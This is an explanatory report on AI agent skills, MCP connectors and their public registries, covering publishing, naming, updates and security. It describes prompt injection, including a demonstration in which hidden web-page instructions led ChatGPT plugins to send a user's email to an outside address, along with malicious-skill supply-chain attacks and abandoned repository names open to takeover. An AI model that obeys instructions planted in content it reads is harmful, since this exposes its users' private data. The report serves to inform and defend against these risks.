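# Open Registries of Skills and Connectors for AI Agents: How They Work and How Safe They Are

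## What skills, connectors and registries are

Skills and connectors are add-ons for AI agents. An agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a program that runs it and lets it take actions, such as sending a message or running a command. A skill gives the agent instructions for a particular task. A connector gives it access to an outside service or device, such as a mailbox, calendar or thermostat. Companies and hobbyists write both and publish them in registries, public catalogues from which other people install them like apps on a phone.

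An agent with a mailbox connector can read and send mail in its user's name, and a skill can tell the agent which files to open. Users often don't know who wrote the connectors and skills they install, and most of the safety questions about registries arise from this.

### From a request to an action

Suppose an employee asks her agent to file an expense claim for a train ticket. The receipt is in her email, the company's rules are in a policy document, and the claim has to go into an accounting system. A language model cannot file the claim by itself. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, its March 2023 announcement of an early add-on system, that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", so some other process has to act on that text.

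That process is the host program, the software that runs the agent, loads its skills and connectors, and carries out the model's requests. The host program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs. In this example, the call might search the mailbox for messages from the railway company since yesterday. The host program carries out the call, usually by sending a request to the mail service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other software. It then adds the search results to the model's input as text, and the model uses them to choose the next step.

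Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, traced this loop through ChatGPT's plugins. The model chose a plugin by reading the description its developer had written. It also worked out what data to send, which could include details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. Users and plugins almost never interacted directly. A publisher's wording therefore influences whether the model uses a tool, and the user may not see what data the tool receives.

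### What a skill adds and what a connector adds

A mailbox connector lets the employee's agent find the receipt, but it doesn't provide her company's reimbursement rules. A skill can supply them. *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md that teaches an agent a task or domain, along with any scripts or reference material it needs. Microsoft (2026) published a sample SKILL.md for expense claims on its developer blog. The top of the file tells the agent to use the skill for questions about expense submissions, reimbursement rules or spending limits. It also lists an author, a version number and a requirement for Python, a programming language. The numbered instructions that follow, which a new colleague could carry out by hand, tell the agent to ask the employee for the receipt and the details, then check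 them against a policy file in the same folder.

The agent first reads each installed skill's short description and loads the full text only if the skill looks useful for the task, according to *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues of 67,453 skills in one registry. The loaded text is added to the model's context window, the text it works from, alongside the user's request. About a fifth of the skills in the study came with bundled files and a tenth came with code, so most skills in that registry are just prose. A skill without code can still be harmful, because prose can direct an agent to read files, run commands or send messages.

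If a skill includes scripts, they usually run on the user's own machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study of malicious skills, that these scripts run with the user's full privileges, which roughly means that a script can open any file the user can. A connector more often does its main work on a computer that belongs to the service.

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. These connectors are called MCP servers. An MCP server presents its tools in a form that any compatible host program can read, so its publisher does not have to build a separate version for each agent. Anthropic introduced the protocol in late 2024. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic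 AI Foundation*.

The distinction between local skills and remote connectors doesn't always hold. Liu and colleagues describe MCP code as running on separately administered servers, but people also run MCP servers on their own computers. Koc and colleagues cite audits in which local servers made major exploits possible.

One registry entry often contains both a skill and a connector, because many tasks need both. To file expense claims correctly, for example, an agent needs both the expense rules and access to the mailbox. OpenAI now calls its packages plugins. According to its developer documentation, a plugin can hold skills, an MCP server, or both when the model needs guidance and access to an outside system. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* advises developers that skills alone are enough when the model can finish the work with instructions and existing tools.

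The vocabulary is loose, even within one company. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, a page for ordinary users, distinguishes plugins, which add capabilities such as finding emails in Gmail or creating calendar events, from skills, which "save how you want those things done".

For example, the *RADAAR* page in ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw, offers a plugin for a commercial service that schedules social media posts, tracks keywords and manages inboxes. The user installs a small package and pastes in an API key, a secret code that identifies the user's account. The agent then has 94 tools, including ones for scheduling posts and sending messages, and the package forwards every call to the company's own MCP server. Users can inspect the package before installing it, but they cannot see what the company's server does with the calls, either now or after its next update.

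### Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

Two kinds of attack recur in research on these add-ons. One is prompt injection, in which a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of an email all as text, so it can mistake one for another. In the expense example, a message in the employee's inbox might contain an instruction for her agent to forward her other mail.

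Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes an early demonstration of this kind by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. ChatGPT used one plugin to open a web page containing hidden instructions, used another to fetch the user's latest email, and then sent the contents to an outside address. The attack could work without a malicious plugin because one plugin could read untrusted pages and the other could read private mail. OpenAI's own testers had found before launch that plugins without safeguards could enable prompt injection and fraudulent email.

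A software supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component that the victim, or the victim's supplier, chose to install. Programmers build on code packages from public catalogues, and attackers have long used those catalogues to spread malware. They may publish a package whose name is one letter different from a popular package's, or take over a trusted maintainer's account. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 74.8 percent of malicious packages in PyPI, the main catalogue for Python code, reached end users.

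Skills carry the same risk, with two differences. A skill starts out with its user's privileges, so the attacker doesn't have to break through any defences first. The harmful part can also be an ordinary English sentence in SKILL.md, which makes the skill a prompt injection as well as a supply-chain attack, and a tool built to recognise malicious code may miss it.

### Earlier add-on stores

Amazon opened its voice assistant Alexa to outside developers in June 2015 and called their add-ons skills. An Alexa skill is closer to what is now called a connector, because Amazon turns the user's speech into a structured request and passes it to a server the developer controls.

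In the 2021 study *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. They also tested the approval process by submitting their own skills. Amazon let them publish under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. A reviewer stopped them from using Philips, which the researchers attributed to different employees applying different standards. In another test, they got a trip planner approved, then changed the code on their server so that it asked users for a phone number. Amazon's rules didn't require a new review for such a change.

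Among Alexa skills that requested permission to access personal data, 23.3 percent did not fully disclose the types of data involved. In the US store, 9,948 skills had the same spoken name as at least one other skill, and Alexa chose which one to open.

The same researchers looked for developers who were using sound-alike names to capture users who wanted other skills, and found no substantial abuse. Their work is strong evidence that Amazon's vetting could fail, because they made it fail, but it doesn't show that many people had taken advantage of this.

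ChatGPT's plugins followed in March 2023, starting with a dozen outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Each plugin came with one description for people and another for the model. Iqbal and colleagues examined the 268 plugins on offer on June 6, 2023. By then, OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before requests that might alter a user's data, among other rules, and said it would remove any plugin that changed after review. The researchers called the restrictions modest and the review process "frail", and found numerous plugins that could mount the kinds of attacks they had catalogued. They noted that some of the problems could have come from bugs or poor practice rather than bad intent.

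OpenAI shut the plugins down on April 9, 2024, according to Timms (2026) in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. It replaced them with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make without writing code. A GPT could include Actions, which connected it to outside services much as plugins had. Users had created more than 3 million GPTs by the time the GPT Store opened in January 2024, two months after OpenAI announced the format. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI promised human and automated review and required builders to verify a profile before listing a GPT.

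Disclosure was still poor. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more items of data, and only 5.8 percent clearly disclosed what they collected. Several Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI's policies explicitly forbade.

OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs. The standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, and the company is helping creators move their work to the new plugins.

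Koc and colleagues interpret this history as extension marketplaces repeatedly outgrowing the systems meant to make them trustworthy. The Alexa and ChatGPT studies support that, but they are an imperfect guide to the harm that agent skills can do, because the earlier add-ons ran on the platform's or developer's servers. A bad add-on could mislead users or mishandle their data, but it could not run a script on their computers.

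### Agent Skills since October 2025

Anthropic developed its skill format while working on Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and launched it in October 2025. Within weeks, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and written software to load them into competing agents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard, Agent Skills, on December 18, 2025. The standard has few requirements. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, wrote that the specification is "deliciously tiny" and can be read in a few minutes, but is also "quite heavily under-specified".

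By October 2026 more than 70 agent platforms supported the standard, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. That month Anthropic gave it to a foundation and reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installs. According to Jones's post *Agent Skills* on the foundation's blog, both counts come from a single registry, skills.sh, which reached them in seven months. They leave out skills shared only through other registries or inside companies.

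The figure of one million skills is also low. In late September 2026, the front page of skills.sh, *The Agent Skills Directory* run by the web-hosting company Vercel, already listed 1,522,971 skills. The install figure counts installations, not people, and a single skill from Vercel accounted for 3.5 million installations.

Four names recur in the research and news on this subject:

- OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public registry of skills and plugins.
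- skills.sh is a registry for many different agents, built by Vercel's Andrew Qu on the Agent Skills standard.
- The MCP Registry is the MCP project's own catalogue of publicly available MCP servers.

Smaller community sites also collect skills automatically from GitHub. In January 2026, three months after the format's launch, Liu and colleagues found 98,380 skills on two of these sites, neither of which vetted the skills it listed.

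## How an assistant acts on email, social media and devices

Suppose a tenant paid a plumber for a repair, the plumber emailed her a receipt, and her landlord has agreed to pay her back. She tells her agent, "send my landlord the receipt from last week." The agent has a mailbox connector and a skill for handling receipts. To carry out the request, the model, the host program and the mail service pass text back and forth several times. With a different connector, the same sequence can publish a post or unlock a front door.

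### One email request, step by step

The host program starts work before the tenant types anything. At the beginning of a session it looks through its skill folders for files named SKILL.md and reads the header of each one. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only two fields in the header: a name of up to 64 characters, and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. A skill for the tenant's request could begin like this:

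```yaml
---
name: send-receipts
description: Finds a receipt in the user's email and sends it to
  someone. Use when the user asks to send, forward or share a
  receipt or proof of payment.
---
```

The host program gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. Anthropic puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The rest of each file stays on disk at first, because a model can work with only so much text at once. That text is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and are unrelated to access tokens. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers of host programs, estimates that each name and description takes 50 to 100 tokens, and recommends keeping the full instructions under 5,000. Twenty skills therefore add at most about 2,000 tokens at the start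 of a session, while loading all twenty in full could take 100,000.

The host program also fetches a list of tools from each connected MCP server. The list includes a schema for each tool, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host program combines these lists into one for the model.

When the tenant's request arrives, the model compares it with the skill descriptions and picks send-receipts. Most host programs leave this choice to the model instead of having a rule that the word "receipt" opens a particular skill. The model then requests the full file from the host program. The instructions might tell the agent to search only the dates the tenant gave, to ask her if several receipts match, and to take the landlord's address from earlier messages. If the skill has scripts or reference files, the agent opens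 them only when the instructions refer to them.

The skill explains the job, but the agent still needs access to the mailbox. Google's *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026) announced a gradual rollout of the company's Workspace MCP server from May 1, 2026. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists nine tools for email, including one for searching, called search_threads. To look for the receipt, the model writes a tool call. This is a simplified version, with an illustrative search:

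```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_threads",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "plumber receipt after:2026/11/23 before:2026/11/30"
    }
  }
}
```

The call contains no password or access token. When the tenant set up the connector, she signed in to her Google account and Google issued a token to the host program, which attaches it to each request it sends to Google's server. A connector on the user's computer can instead keep the token and attach it to its own requests. The token identifies the mailbox, and its scopes limit what the software may do there.

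Google searches the mailbox and returns the matching conversations. The host program adds them to the model's context as text, and the model calls a second tool, get_thread, to read the one that looks right. Errors also reach the model through the host program. If the model writes a date in the wrong format, for example, the host program should show it the error so that it can correct the call and try again.

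What happens next depends on the connector. Google's server has a tool for creating drafts but none for sending them, so the tenant finds a draft in Gmail, checks it and sends it herself. Arcade, another company, offers a set of tools called *Gmail* that can send new messages, replies and forwards, and can attach files from the user's computer. A server listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a tool with the description "Send an email immediately from the given account." The tenant may not know whether her request will produce a draft or a delivered email.

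Once the mail service has acted, it returns a confirmation, and the model uses that to tell the tenant what it has done.

The host program can ask for her approval before any of these calls. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the host program show the inputs before sending them. The rules don't require a particular interface, so the amount of checking varies between host programs.

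### Posts on social media

An email goes to the people its sender chose, but anyone may be able to read a social media post. Followers and automated programs can copy the post within seconds, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

X, formerly Twitter, opened its own hosted MCP server on June 30, 2026, according to mcp.directory's *X (Twitter) MCP Server* (2026). An agent can use it to search posts, manage bookmarks, and draft and publish Articles, X's long posts. To act as the user, the agent goes through a bridge, a small program on the user's computer. The first time it runs, the bridge opens a browser for the user to log in. After that, it renews the access token automatically and adds it to every call it forwards to X.

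X warns that this login authorises whichever account is open in the browser. Someone who runs a shop's account as well as her own could easily connect the wrong one. The agent can check which account it is using, but may have no reason to. Users who only want to search can choose a simpler setup with a read-only token, which does not let the agent act as any user.

Articles have separate steps for drafting and publishing, so a person can read the text in between. Other connectors publish in one step. Glama's *mcp x* describes an unofficial connector with 42 tools, one of which creates a public post as soon as the agent calls it. Its developer warns that "this is not a sandbox", that every call acts as a real X account, and that deletion is irreversible.

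### Locks and thermostats

An agent often reaches household devices through a home hub, a computer in the house that controls equipment from different manufacturers. Home Assistant is widely used software for such hubs. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes the software's official connector, which makes the hub an MCP server for agents such as ChatGPT and Claude.

If the tenant asks Claude to turn down the heating, Claude's tool call travels over the internet to the hub in her home, which sends a command to the thermostat. Claude connects to the hub from the cloud even if she is using the Claude app on a computer in the same room, so the hub has to be reachable from the internet.

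When an agent controls a device, its mistakes have physical effects that it may not be able to correct in time. If it unlocks the wrong door, someone may walk in before it locks the door again. Device commands also have more precise meanings than everyday speech. According to Home Assistant's *Unlock lock*, "unlock" leaves a door on its latch, while "open" releases the latch on locks that support it, so the door can be pushed open. A person who says "open the front door" could mean either.

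Home Assistant has users choose which devices its voice assistants can control. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this is to stop people from operating locks and garage doors by accident. The connector for outside agents only partly follows that choice. It has two built-in sets of tools:

- Device control reaches only the devices the user has chosen.
- The other set manages Home Assistant itself. It can read the state of every device and perform any action.

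A new connection offers both sets by default, although the user must sign in with an administrator account. A user who deliberately left the front door off her list may still have given the agent a way to unlock it. She can switch the connection to read-only, but that option is off at first. Claude asks permission before using one of the hub's tools, unless she has told it to always allow that tool.

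The list of chosen devices may include some the user does not expect. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that nothing is on the list until the user adds it. On the project's forum, however, Linwood reported in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant* that one of two door locks was on the list, when he had expected neither. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* reports more than 300 entries there by default. These two reports don't show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to check the list before connecting an agent.

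### Where the code runs and who can change it

The tenant's agent could reach her mailbox through a skill whose scripts run on her computer, through an MCP server on her computer, or through a connector that someone else hosts.

| | Skill with local scripts | Local MCP server | Hosted connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the user's computer, when the agent runs a script | On the user's computer, as a separate program | On the operator's computers |
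| Who holds the credentials | The user, in files or settings that the script can read | The user, usually in files or settings on the same computer | The host program, the operator, or both |
| Who can change the behaviour later | The publisher, through an update, and anyone who can edit the folder | The publisher, through an update | The operator, at any time |

Skills are the easiest of these to alter because they are ordinary files. Some host programs reread a skill's instructions each time the agent uses it, so an edit can take effect mid-session. The agent could make such an edit itself if it has permission to change files in the skill's folder.

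*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of a local MCP server have full control of the credentials and the running program. In practice, that control depends on how they install the server. X's instructions for its bridge use a launcher that downloads the program from a public package catalogue without specifying a version, so a later download could contain different code even if the user has not changed her settings.

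A hosted connector needs little or no installation, but its operator controls the code. For example, Obot, which is neither Google nor the maker of the user's agent, runs the server for its *Gmail* connector, handles the Google sign-in and renews the access token. The connector can send mail, but Obot plans to point the same catalogue entry to Google's own server once that server leaves preview. Unless Google adds a sending tool by then, the user's agent will be able to draft mail but no longer send it, even if the user has changed nothing.

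That change would make the connector less powerful, but an operator can add tools just as easily. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time. The server can notify host programs of a change only if they have subscribed to notices, and the protocol doesn't guarantee delivery. It also has no way to signal that a tool now works differently if its name and description stay the same.

Code running on the tenant's own computer may be able to open her other files, and the operator of a hosted connector may handle her mail where she can't see it, so neither location is safer in every respect.

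Many connectors mix these arrangements. X's bridge runs on the user's computer and keeps the token there, but X's server carries out the requests. Home Assistant reverses the usual pattern, with the connector running in the user's home and the agent calling it from outside.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Unlike an email filter, which applies the same rule to every message, an agent acts on a model's interpretation of text. That interpretation can be wrong even when every publisher is honest and every program works as designed.

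Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe the choice of a tool formally. Each tool $t_i$ has a name, a description, a schema and the code that does the work. The model never sees the code. Given a request $q$, it picks the tool that seems most likely to be right on the basis of the other three:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t_i} P(t_i \mid q, \text{name}_i, \text{description}_i, \text{schema}_i)$$

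The model may fail to use a suitable tool, usually because the tool's description is too vague. It may also pick the wrong tool because another tool's description seems to fit the request better.

Poor tool descriptions are common. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 73 percent had repeated tool names, 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for an input, and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returned. When they edited descriptions to test the effect on a model's choices, how well the description explained the tool's purpose had the largest effect, 11.6 percent, followed by the description's accuracy, at 8.8 percent. When several servers did the same job, the model chose the one with a description written to the researchers' standard 72 percent of the time, against a baseline of 20 percent. The study did not measure how often a bad choice caused harm. Still, the wording of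 a description can determine which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, and dishonest publishers can exploit this.

Skills have the same weakness. The Agent Skills specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description because it doesn't specify when to use the skill. Two skills can also have the same name. If one belongs to the user's current project and the other is the user's own, host programs use the project's version. The developers' guide recommends that host programs log a warning when this happens, but a user who doesn't read the log may not realise that the agent is following different instructions.

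Even with the right skill and tool, the agent can fill in the wrong details. The tenant may have received two receipts last week. "Last week" could mean the previous calendar week or the past seven days. Her mailbox may contain messages from both a former landlord and the current one. Software can check a tool call against the tool's schema and reject an address with no @ sign, but it will accept the former landlord's address because the format is valid.

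When a long conversation fills the model's context, some host programs shorten or remove older text, which may include a skill's instructions. The agent then continues without them, and no error appears. If the receipts skill told the agent to show the user every message before sending it, the agent could stop doing so partway through the session. The developers' guide recommends protecting skill instructions from being trimmed.

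An agent can also repeat a correct action by mistake. An MCP server can pause during a tool call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. Previously, the connection had to stay open until the user answered. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* explains that, since the July 2026 version of MCP, the host program instead sends the original call again with the user's answer attached. TinyFish quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. Unless the connector or the mail service detects the repeat, the landlord could get two copies of the receipt. A repeated payment would be more serious.

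When assistants control household devices, their usual mistake is to act on more devices than the user intended. In a forum thread titled *Disable "All Lights" actions?*, a Home Assistant user complained that a voice assistant switched every light in the home in response to about 3 percent of requests, by the user's estimate. That was often enough to make the user reluctant to try more advanced assistants, for fear of waking someone. In another thread, *"off" triggers intent "name: HassTurnOff"*, a user gave the example of someone who says "turn all lights off" and means one room, but the AI turns off the lights in the whole house.

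The language model doesn't always cause these errors. Home Assistant also uses fixed templates to match spoken sentences to commands, and people in the second thread suspected that a template was at fault. The commands can also be misunderstood. According to *Built-in intents*, a Home Assistant reference for developers, the commands for turning things on and off don't have to name a device or a room. For a lock, "on" means lock and "off" means unlock, according to a 2024 copy of the program's code on sudo.is. If a model responded to "turn everything off, I'm going to bed" by sending the "off" command to the front door lock, it would unlock the door.

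## How registries publish, name and update skills

A developer who wants to share the send-receipts skill can upload its files to ClawHub, which stores a copy and sends it to users. If she uses skills.sh instead, the files stay in her Git repository, a folder with a recorded history of every change, and users download them from there. A developer with a mailbox connector can add it to the MCP Registry, which stores a description of the connector and the address of a package or server kept elsewhere.

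Whoever holds the files can change them or lose them, so this decision affects users long after they install something.

### ClawHub

To publish on ClawHub, a developer signs in with a GitHub account and uploads the skill's folder. A user-written guide on ClawHub lists an error message shown when ClawHub rejects a GitHub account for being less than 14 days old. This age requirement slows down someone who opens accounts in bulk, but it doesn't verify the developer's identity.

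According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub checks that a publisher's login lets them publish under the owner name they have chosen, which can be their own or an organisation's. It checks the skill's name, version and files, stores the upload as pending, and runs automated security checks on exactly those files. Until the release passes, nobody can find it in search or install it. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

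The owner's handle is part of the skill's address. If the developer's handle is rosa, users install @rosa/send-receipts. ClawHub enforces this strictly for plugins, so it would reject a plugin called @openclaw/mail from anyone without access to the openclaw account. If a stranger registers a company's name as a handle before the company does, the company can ask staff to review the claim. OpenClaw says staff may transfer, rename or hide the name, among other outcomes. ClawHub also reserves 16 topic labels, including "verified", "official" and "trusted", so publishers can't add them to their own skills.

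A plugin's publisher can set ClawHub to accept automated releases from a specific GitHub repository without storing a long-lived password in the repository. Skills don't have this option yet, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*, the manual for ClawHub's command-line program. Their publishers use a token, which the program saves in a settings file. Malicious software on a developer's computer could steal the token and publish under the developer's name.

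ClawHub's API once returned the email address attached to each publisher's GitHub account, according to *Context Matters*, a study of skill registries (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). ClawHub's website didn't show these addresses, and GitHub profiles don't show them by default.

A user can therefore conclude from a ClawHub listing that someone with access to the owner's account uploaded the files and that the files passed automated checks. The listing covers only those files, not the company server behind a plugin like RADAAR's or a web page that a skill directs the agent to for further instructions.

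### skills.sh

Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes skills.sh as "a leaderboard, not a registry". To publish a skill, a developer only has to put it in a public GitHub repository. The skill appears in the listings after someone installs it with Vercel's command-line installer, which sends the site an anonymous usage report. Holzbauer and colleagues found that skills.sh did not authenticate publishers, so anyone who can change a skill's GitHub repository can change the skill.

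Users can also install skills without going through the site. Vercel Labs' *skills*, the installer's manual, lists GitHub, GitLab and other Git addresses, as well as local folders, as valid sources. The installer sends no report if the user has turned off usage reporting, so people may be using skills that skills.sh has never listed.

For each skill, the site shows a link to the repository, an install count and the results of security audits by partner companies. Vercel also uses a language model to review skills automatically. An install report triggers the review, and the system reviews a skill again if its files have changed since the last review. The first person to install a new version may therefore receive it before it is reviewed.

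skills.sh states that it "cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill" and encourages users to read a skill's SKILL.md before installing it. Users who find a problem should open an issue in the author's own repository, according to skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That works for a bug but is little use if the author is malicious, although the site also has a contact page for reporting issues.

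The install count is weak evidence about the files a new user will get. Vercel merges the counts when a developer renames a repository or moves a skill to another repository, so the total can include installs of much older content. People also began trying to inflate their counts within days of the site's launch, and Vercel built a system to detect such attempts.

### The MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched its registry as a preview in September 2025. In late November 2026, its documentation still described the registry as a preview and warned of possible "breaking changes or data resets". The project doesn't guarantee that the registry will stay online or keep its data.

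According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the catalogue contains only metadata: a connector's name and description, where to find it, and how to start it. The code stays in a public package catalogue, such as PyPI or its JavaScript counterpart, npm, or on the operator's own computers. A shortened entry for a mailbox connector could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.rosa/mailbox",
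  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@rosa/mailbox-connector",
      "version": "1.0.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first part of the name, io.github.rosa, belongs to whoever controls the GitHub account rosa. To use it, the developer signs in to GitHub through the registry's publishing tool, and GitHub confirms which account is hers. She can also publish under an organisation's name if she is one of its owners on GitHub. Ordinary members no longer can, because the old rule let any member overwrite the organisation's connectors.

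A company can use its internet domain instead. The owner of example.com gets names that begin with com.example, the domain written backwards. To prove it controls the domain, the company creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key either in a file on its website or in the domain's DNS records, the settings that direct its internet traffic. Only someone who controls the domain can put a key in either place. When the company logs in to publish, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key.

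The registry also checks the link between an entry and its package. An npm package must contain a field that matches the connector's registry name, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*. Without this check, a developer could list a well-known company's package as her own. For hosted connectors, the registry verifies that the publisher controls the name, but not that she controls the web address in the entry, according to the Model Context Protocol publishing guide.

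A user who sees com.example/mailbox can infer that the publisher controlled example.com when the entry went up. This makes it harder to impersonate a company, but it doesn't show that the connector is safe, since an attacker can open and verify a GitHub account like anyone else, and an honest company can publish a connector with a serious flaw. The registry leaves code scanning to the package catalogues and to the marketplaces that reuse its data.

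Moderation is light as well. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users of the Model Context Protocol's registry to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and connectors that don't work, but they leave up connectors with known security vulnerabilities.

An organisation that publishes automatically stores a credential that can publish any connector under its verified name. Anyone who steals the credential can publish an entry under the same name as the organisation's real ones. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises treating the credential as highly valuable.

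Most users never see the registry. The Model Context Protocol project built it for marketplaces, which copy its entries and can add ratings or security scans, and doesn't intend host programs to read it directly. The project's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that marketplaces copy new data about once an hour. When the maintainers remove a connector, they change its status to "deleted" but usually leave the entry readable, so a marketplace that doesn't check the status field may keep offering it.

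| | ClawHub | skills.sh | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a publisher must prove | Access to the owner's account, through a GitHub login | Nothing to the site; GitHub controls who can edit the repository | Control of the GitHub account or domain in the name |
| What the registry stores | The files themselves | A link, an install count and audit results | A name, version, description and address |
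| Where the code is | On ClawHub | In the publisher's Git repository | In a package catalogue or on the operator's server |
| What a listing establishes | These files passed automated checks | Someone installed the skill, and it did not fail every partner audit | The publisher controlled the name at the time |

### Versions, hashes and updates

A version number is a label that the publisher or registry assigns. It identifies particular files only if something stops the publisher from reusing the number for different files.

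On ClawHub, a new skill starts at version 1.0.0, and each later change gets the next number unless the publisher picks another. Publishers can withdraw an old version but can't reuse its number for different contents. The label "latest" normally points to the highest version number, but publishers can point it back to an earlier release if they publish a new one by mistake. Someone who installs a skill without specifying a version gets the release labeled "latest" at the time.

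In the MCP Registry, each release of a connector needs its own version string, and the publisher can't edit the entry afterwards. The Model Context Protocol project recommends conventional version numbers, such as 1.2.3, but accepts almost any text. If the registry can't interpret the text as a version number, it marks the release as the latest.

These rules keep the entry from changing, but the code it points to can still change. Say a bookkeeper installs version 1.0.0 of a hosted mailbox connector in January, when its sending tool only delivers messages. In March the operator changes the server so that the tool also keeps a copy of each message. The registry entry still has version 1.0.0 and the same web address. The tool's name and description haven't changed, so her host program has nothing new to show her.

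A content hash can detect this kind of change when there are files to check. It is a short code that a program calculates from the files. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single letter produces a completely different code. If two people calculate the same hash, they can treat their files as identical.

The MCP Registry requires a hash only for MCPB packages, which are downloadable bundles. The registry doesn't check the hash, but host programs check it before they install the bundle. Entries for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can specify either a hash or a label. The publisher can usually move a label to a different image. Hashes can't help the bookkeeper because the code that changed was never on her computer.

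Installers record what they installed in a lockfile. For skills in a shared project, the format used by Vercel's installer includes each skill's source and a hash of its folder. agentskills-cli, a separate installer that uses the same format, calculates the hash from the path and contents of every file. A team can recalculate the hash later to check whether the skill on disk has changed. A matching hash doesn't mean that the skill was safe to begin with, and if a team accepts a bad update, the installer will record the bad version in the lockfile.

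Before updating a skill, ClawHub's program compares the user's local files with the published versions. If the files match a known version, it installs the new release without asking for confirmation. If the user has edited them, it overwrites the changes only when the user confirms or uses a "force" option. Users can also pin a skill, which keeps it at the installed version until they unpin it, even if they use "force". Pinning blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates.

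Vercel's installer has a command that updates every installed skill to its latest version. A person, a scheduled job or an agent with command-line access can run it. Connectors may not need an update command. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes host programs that fetch new tool descriptions from their connectors when the programs restart. A user who restarts her agent can therefore get different tools without installing anything.

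### Deleted names and new owners

People keep using a skill's name after its publisher has abandoned the skill. The name remains in lockfiles, tutorials and the instructions of other skills, and anyone who takes it over inherits some of the trust people had in the original skill.

When a publisher deletes a skill from ClawHub, the registry reserves its name for 30 days. A permanent reservation would be safer, since a tutorial that mentions the skill can easily stay online for longer than that. But the skill's address also includes its owner's handle, which limits the danger. To impersonate @rosa/send-receipts, a stranger would need the handle rosa as well as the skill's name.

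ClawHub also lets publishers rename a skill, merge it into another of their skills, or transfer it to someone else. After a rename or merge, the old name redirects to the new one, so an old link to a receipts skill could lead to a larger skill that also handles invoices. The recipient normally has to accept a transfer before it takes effect, but people who have already installed the skill don't have to agree to it.

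skills.sh depends on names that GitHub controls. Holzbauer and colleagues, whose main interest was how often scanners flag harmless skills, ran into the consequences while gathering their data in early 2026. They collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, a third registry called SkillsDirectory, and GitHub itself. Another 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories that the listings pointed to. That is about a fifth of the 112,631 entries they found on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, the two registries that rely on outside repositories. Developers had often reorganised their folders, which broke the links. A further 188 repositories had become private or required a login.

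A missing skill usually causes only a failed installation, but an address that someone else can claim is more dangerous. When a developer renames her GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. The old account name becomes available, however, and whoever registers it may be able to create a repository at the old address. An installer that follows an outdated listing would then download that person's files under the original skill's name. GitHub prevents this for repositories whose downloads have passed a certain threshold, but new or little-used skills may fall below it.

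To find out how many skills were at risk, the researchers registered the abandoned account names themselves. They typed the old repository names into GitHub's form without creating the repositories, which showed whether GitHub would have allowed it. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 listed skills depended on them:

- On skills.sh, 77 skills pointed to five of the repositories. The median skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032.
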